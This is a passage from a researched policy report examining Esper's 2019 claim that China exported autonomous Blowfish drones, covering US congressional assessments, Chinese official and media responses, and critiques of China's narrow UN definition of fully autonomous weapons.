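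Kania warned that Ziyan's capabilities "cannot be confirmed". She also found no direct evidence that China's own armed forces had fielded a weapon that fully met their definition of an "AI weapon", one that pursues, distinguishes and destroys targets automatically. She added that Chinese capabilities very probably went beyond what public sources reveal. Her findings therefore don't rule out that the Blowfish could do what the headlines claimed, but they give no positive reason to believe it.

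### Official assessments and fact-checks

No fact-checking organisation appears to have examined Esper's claim or the headlines. The nearest thing to a fact-check is a series of papers by Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who became more cautious over time.

In April 2021 Sayler repeated almost all of the merged story in the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. She wrongly credited Esper with noting that Ziyan had advertised "a fully autonomous system, the Blowfish A3", and added that the company had reportedly exported it to the Middle East, without commenting on whether the advertising was true. Her February 2024 report on emerging military technologies left out the export and added the caveat about accuracy.

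A year later, the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), an update of the 2021 paper, omitted the passage on Ziyan and did not mention the company, the Blowfish or Esper. Sayler gave no reason. She may have needed room in a short paper for a new passage on the war in Ukraine, so it would be wrong to read the deletion as a retraction. But the claim is no longer among the examples she gives Congress. Her March 2026 primer on American policy names no Chinese weapon either, and lists the progress of America's competitors as a question for Congress to ask.

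Sayler kept the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars. Its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous, and some analysts consider it a lethal autonomous weapon. Israel has reportedly exported it to five countries, including Turkey and China. This makes the Harpy, rather than a Chinese drone, the best-documented candidate for a drone that could pick its own targets and was already in the Middle East when Esper spoke.

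## How China responded

No official Chinese reply to Esper's drone claim has been found, though officials may have given one. The transcript of one Foreign Ministry briefing from that week is missing from the material found, and searches in Chinese for Esper's name (埃斯珀) with the words for "drone" and "Middle East" cover only a small part of the Chinese press. China did have a public position on autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that it could call for a ban while Ziyan went on selling the Blowfish.

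### Official briefings

China's Foreign Ministry took questions less than a day after Esper spoke. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on November 6, 2019*, the ministry's transcript, records questions about Cuba, Canadian meat, Iran's nuclear programme and Afghanistan, but no mention of Esper or drones. One reporter asked about Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, who had criticised China's treatment of the Uyghurs on the day Esper spoke. Geng replied that China "deplores and firmly opposes" such remarks.

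Reporters asked about Pompeo again on 8 November, this time about his comments in Germany on the Chinese Communist Party. According to the transcript on a China Daily website, the ministry's spokesperson accused him of hyping up a supposed "China threat" and urged him to "stop badmouthing China". The other questions were mostly about trade, the South China Sea and upcoming summits. The ministry answered American criticism bluntly when reporters raised it, so it probably said nothing about drones on those two days because no one asked. The transcript for 7 November is missing.

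The Defense Ministry held a press conference on 28 November, more than three weeks after the speech. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. warships' trespassing in South China Sea* (2019) reported that its spokesman, Ren Guoqiang, called American patrols there "a highly dangerous provocation". CGTN's *Chinese Defense Ministry* (2019) covered his remarks on the army's garrison in Hong Kong. No full transcript has been found, so Ren may have taken a question about drones that these outlets did not report.

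### Chinese accounts of drone exports

Chinese officials would have had little reason to deny the first half of Esper's claim, because state media and manufacturers present drone exports as a success. For the state-run China Daily, Zhao (2025), in *Chinese drones a 'sharp' weapon in terror fight*, interviewed a manager at the China Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics, which makes the Caihong ("Rainbow") series, including the CH-4. The manager said the academy had sold more than 200 midsize and large combat drones to over ten countries and that deliveries abroad had begun in 2003.

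Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Chinese news magazine, boasted of the drone exports Esper had warned about. It wrote that the Caihong and Wing Loong had earned a good reputation in the Middle East for their low price and ease of use. It also said that Iraq's CH-4s had performed no worse in combat than comparable American drones, and that their results had astonished countries in the region. This account is hard to reconcile with the maintenance problems that grounded most of Iraq's CH-4s.

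Some Chinese researchers have been more worried. Zhu Quangang (2022) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued in *中东地区军用无人机的扩散、应用及其安全影响*, a study of the spread of military drones in the Middle East, that drones had changed how governments there deter one another and made the region's security harder to manage. He wrote that they had spread fastest since 2014, partly because of a more open international market. He recommended stronger constraints on the states and armed groups that have drones, and rules on how they use them. In his summary, he did not propose that suppliers sell fewer.

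### Reactions to the conference and to American AI ethics

The closest documented reactions come from a study by CSET, the Georgetown centre whose newsletter had covered the conference. Between 14 November 2019 and 27 January 2020, its researchers searched Google, Baidu and the messaging app WeChat for Chinese commentary on three American actions: the blacklisting of 28 Chinese organisations over abuses in Xinjiang, the Defense Innovation Board's principles for military AI, and the NSCAI's interim report.

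The study does not mention Esper's sentences about drones. This is only weak evidence that the Chinese press ignored them, because the researchers chose keywords for those three subjects and could have missed an article about drone exports.

CSET found no editorials on the interim report in official Communist Party media. Commercial outlets wrote about it, and some also covered the conference. In an article on 8 November, Forward Business Intelligence, a private research firm in Shenzhen, mocked American officials at the conference for being "nervous" about a Chinese kindergarten textbook on AI. The firm complained of "alarmist rhetoric" but conceded that American fears about AI were "not entirely unjustified". It was acknowledging that China was a serious competitor in AI, not that Chinese companies were selling autonomous weapons.

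Duowei News, a Beijing-based site for Chinese readers overseas, also reported on the conference that day. It argued that partisanship was holding back American AI policy and that giant companies such as Google were drawing investment away from smaller ones. It praised the "foresight and boldness" of China's government but admitted that Chinese AI chips lagged well behind American ones.

Another outlet, TMTPost, raised the problem that had prompted Esper's appeal to industry. Its interviewer asked the commission's leaders whether other companies would follow Google, which had pulled out of a Pentagon project to help military drones recognise objects. Bob Work, the vice chairman, said they would not.

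On 4 November, the day before Esper's speech, two Chinese commentators criticised the US Defense Innovation Board's AI principles, which Esper would praise at the conference. Li Zheng, of a think tank associated with China's main intelligence agency, wrote in The Beijing News that none of the five principles restricted lethal uses of AI. He thought they were meant to coax the American public into accepting an army equipped with AI. Yang Yuze, a columnist for Changjiang Daily, called them "false ethics" because they took almost no account of the people AI weapons would be used against.

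Li was right that the principles left room for lethal AI, and Pentagon policy did not forbid autonomous weapons either. His contrast between the United States and a China opposed to the "militarization of AI" was less convincing. Kania recounts that a national plan of July 2017 called for more AI in Chinese command decisions and defence equipment, and that Xi Jinping told a party congress that autumn to speed up "military intelligentization". CSET also cautioned that neither article necessarily represented the Communist Party's view. Two state-affiliated technology think tanks published long summaries of the principles that month without judging them.

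### China's call for a ban

On 25 October 2019, eleven days before Esper's speech, the Chinese delegation told a UN General Assembly committee that the world needed a legally binding agreement on "fully-autonomous lethal weapons" in order "to prevent automated killing by machines". This might well look hypocritical alongside the claim that China was exporting such weapons. Kania compared the UN statement with Esper's warning and wrote that China's diplomacy had previously contradicted its apparent activities.

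Whether there was a contradiction depends on what China meant by a fully autonomous weapon. Its position paper of 11 April 2018, written for a UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, defined such weapons by five features. The table compares each feature with descriptions of the Blowfish by Ziyan and the trade press.

| Feature | What China's paper meant | The Blowfish as advertised |
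|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon can kill | Yes. It can carry a machine gun, rockets or shells |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control at any point in the task | No. Someone designates the target and orders the attack |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | No. It has a control link, and Ziyan is not known to have advertised a drone that nobody could call off |
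| Indiscriminate effect | It attacks "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | No. Ziyan promised "targeted precision strikes" |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond what people expect | No. The known advertising does not mention learning |

A weapon presumably needed all five features to fall under the ban, since lethality alone would cover every rifle. The Blowfish is lethal but has none of the other four features, so under this definition Ziyan could sell it to anyone without undermining China's position at the UN.

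China's definition would exclude the Blowfish even if the drone could do what the headlines claimed. A Blowfish sent to attack any trucks in a yard would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition but not under China's, because a person would have set the task and could still cancel it, and the drone would attack only trucks.

Even if Ziyan built a drone that took off by itself, hunted for trucks and could not be recalled, the drone would fall outside the definition unless it also attacked indiscriminately and learned new abilities in the field.

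At the experts' meeting in April 2018, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to ban "the use of" fully autonomous lethal weapons. Taken literally, such a ban would also leave countries free to develop these weapons and sell them abroad. A campaign group posting from the room reported the wording, and Kania confirmed it with other attendees.

### Criticism of the definition

Gregory Allen called the definition "bizarrely narrow" in his CNAS report. He argued that a ban based on it would be "both unnecessary and useless", and that China had won good publicity for supporting restrictions without having to give up any weapon it was developing. He considered this the strongest sign that China might be insincere in its expressed concern about an AI arms race.

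Allen did not think the concern was necessarily false, however. In 2018 a Chinese official had told him privately that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", since a government that risks no soldiers may be more willing to attack. A scholar at a Chinese military think tank had supported something like arms control for military robots, though he expected it to be very difficult because AI is cheap and hard to monitor. Allen pointed out that countries have often lamented arms races while taking part in them.

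Kania explained why hardly anyone would want a weapon with these features. No armed force seems interested in a weapon that its own operators cannot stop. A weapon that attacks indiscriminately would already violate the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. One that kept learning during a battle would give the enemy a chance to teach it the wrong things. She concluded that the definition left out the systems that most militaries, including China's, were developing.

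Her main explanation was that China wanted to appear to support the movement for a ban while continuing to work on autonomous weapons. She connected this with what Chinese strategists call "legal warfare", using law to constrain an opponent while avoiding the same constraints. Alternatively, she suggested in a footnote, the Foreign Ministry, which the military has sometimes sidelined on these issues, may have had no clear or agreed position to present.

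Other evidence in Kania's paper is consistent with the footnote. The Chinese military had no known equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and its writers used several overlapping terms. Its definition of an "AI weapon", in an official 2011 dictionary, was much broader than the one the diplomats presented in 2018. A Blowfish that selected trucks as targets by itself would probably meet the 2011 definition.

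The explanations are compatible, since diplomats who could not commit the military to anything would have had good reason to propose a ban that would not restrict it. Kania also found no clear evidence that China's military was more eager than other militaries to take people out of decisions. She thought the Communist Party's insistence on controlling the armed forces might even make its leaders reluctant to hand decisions to machines.

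The United States was in a weak position to press China on this because it also opposed a ban. According to Kania, so did Russia, Israel and France. China's stated position was therefore stricter than the American one, but neither government was offering to give up a weapon it was likely to want. When Kania's paper came out in April 2020, the Chinese delegation had not clarified its definition further. She thought China's position might change as it became more involved in setting international rules for AI.
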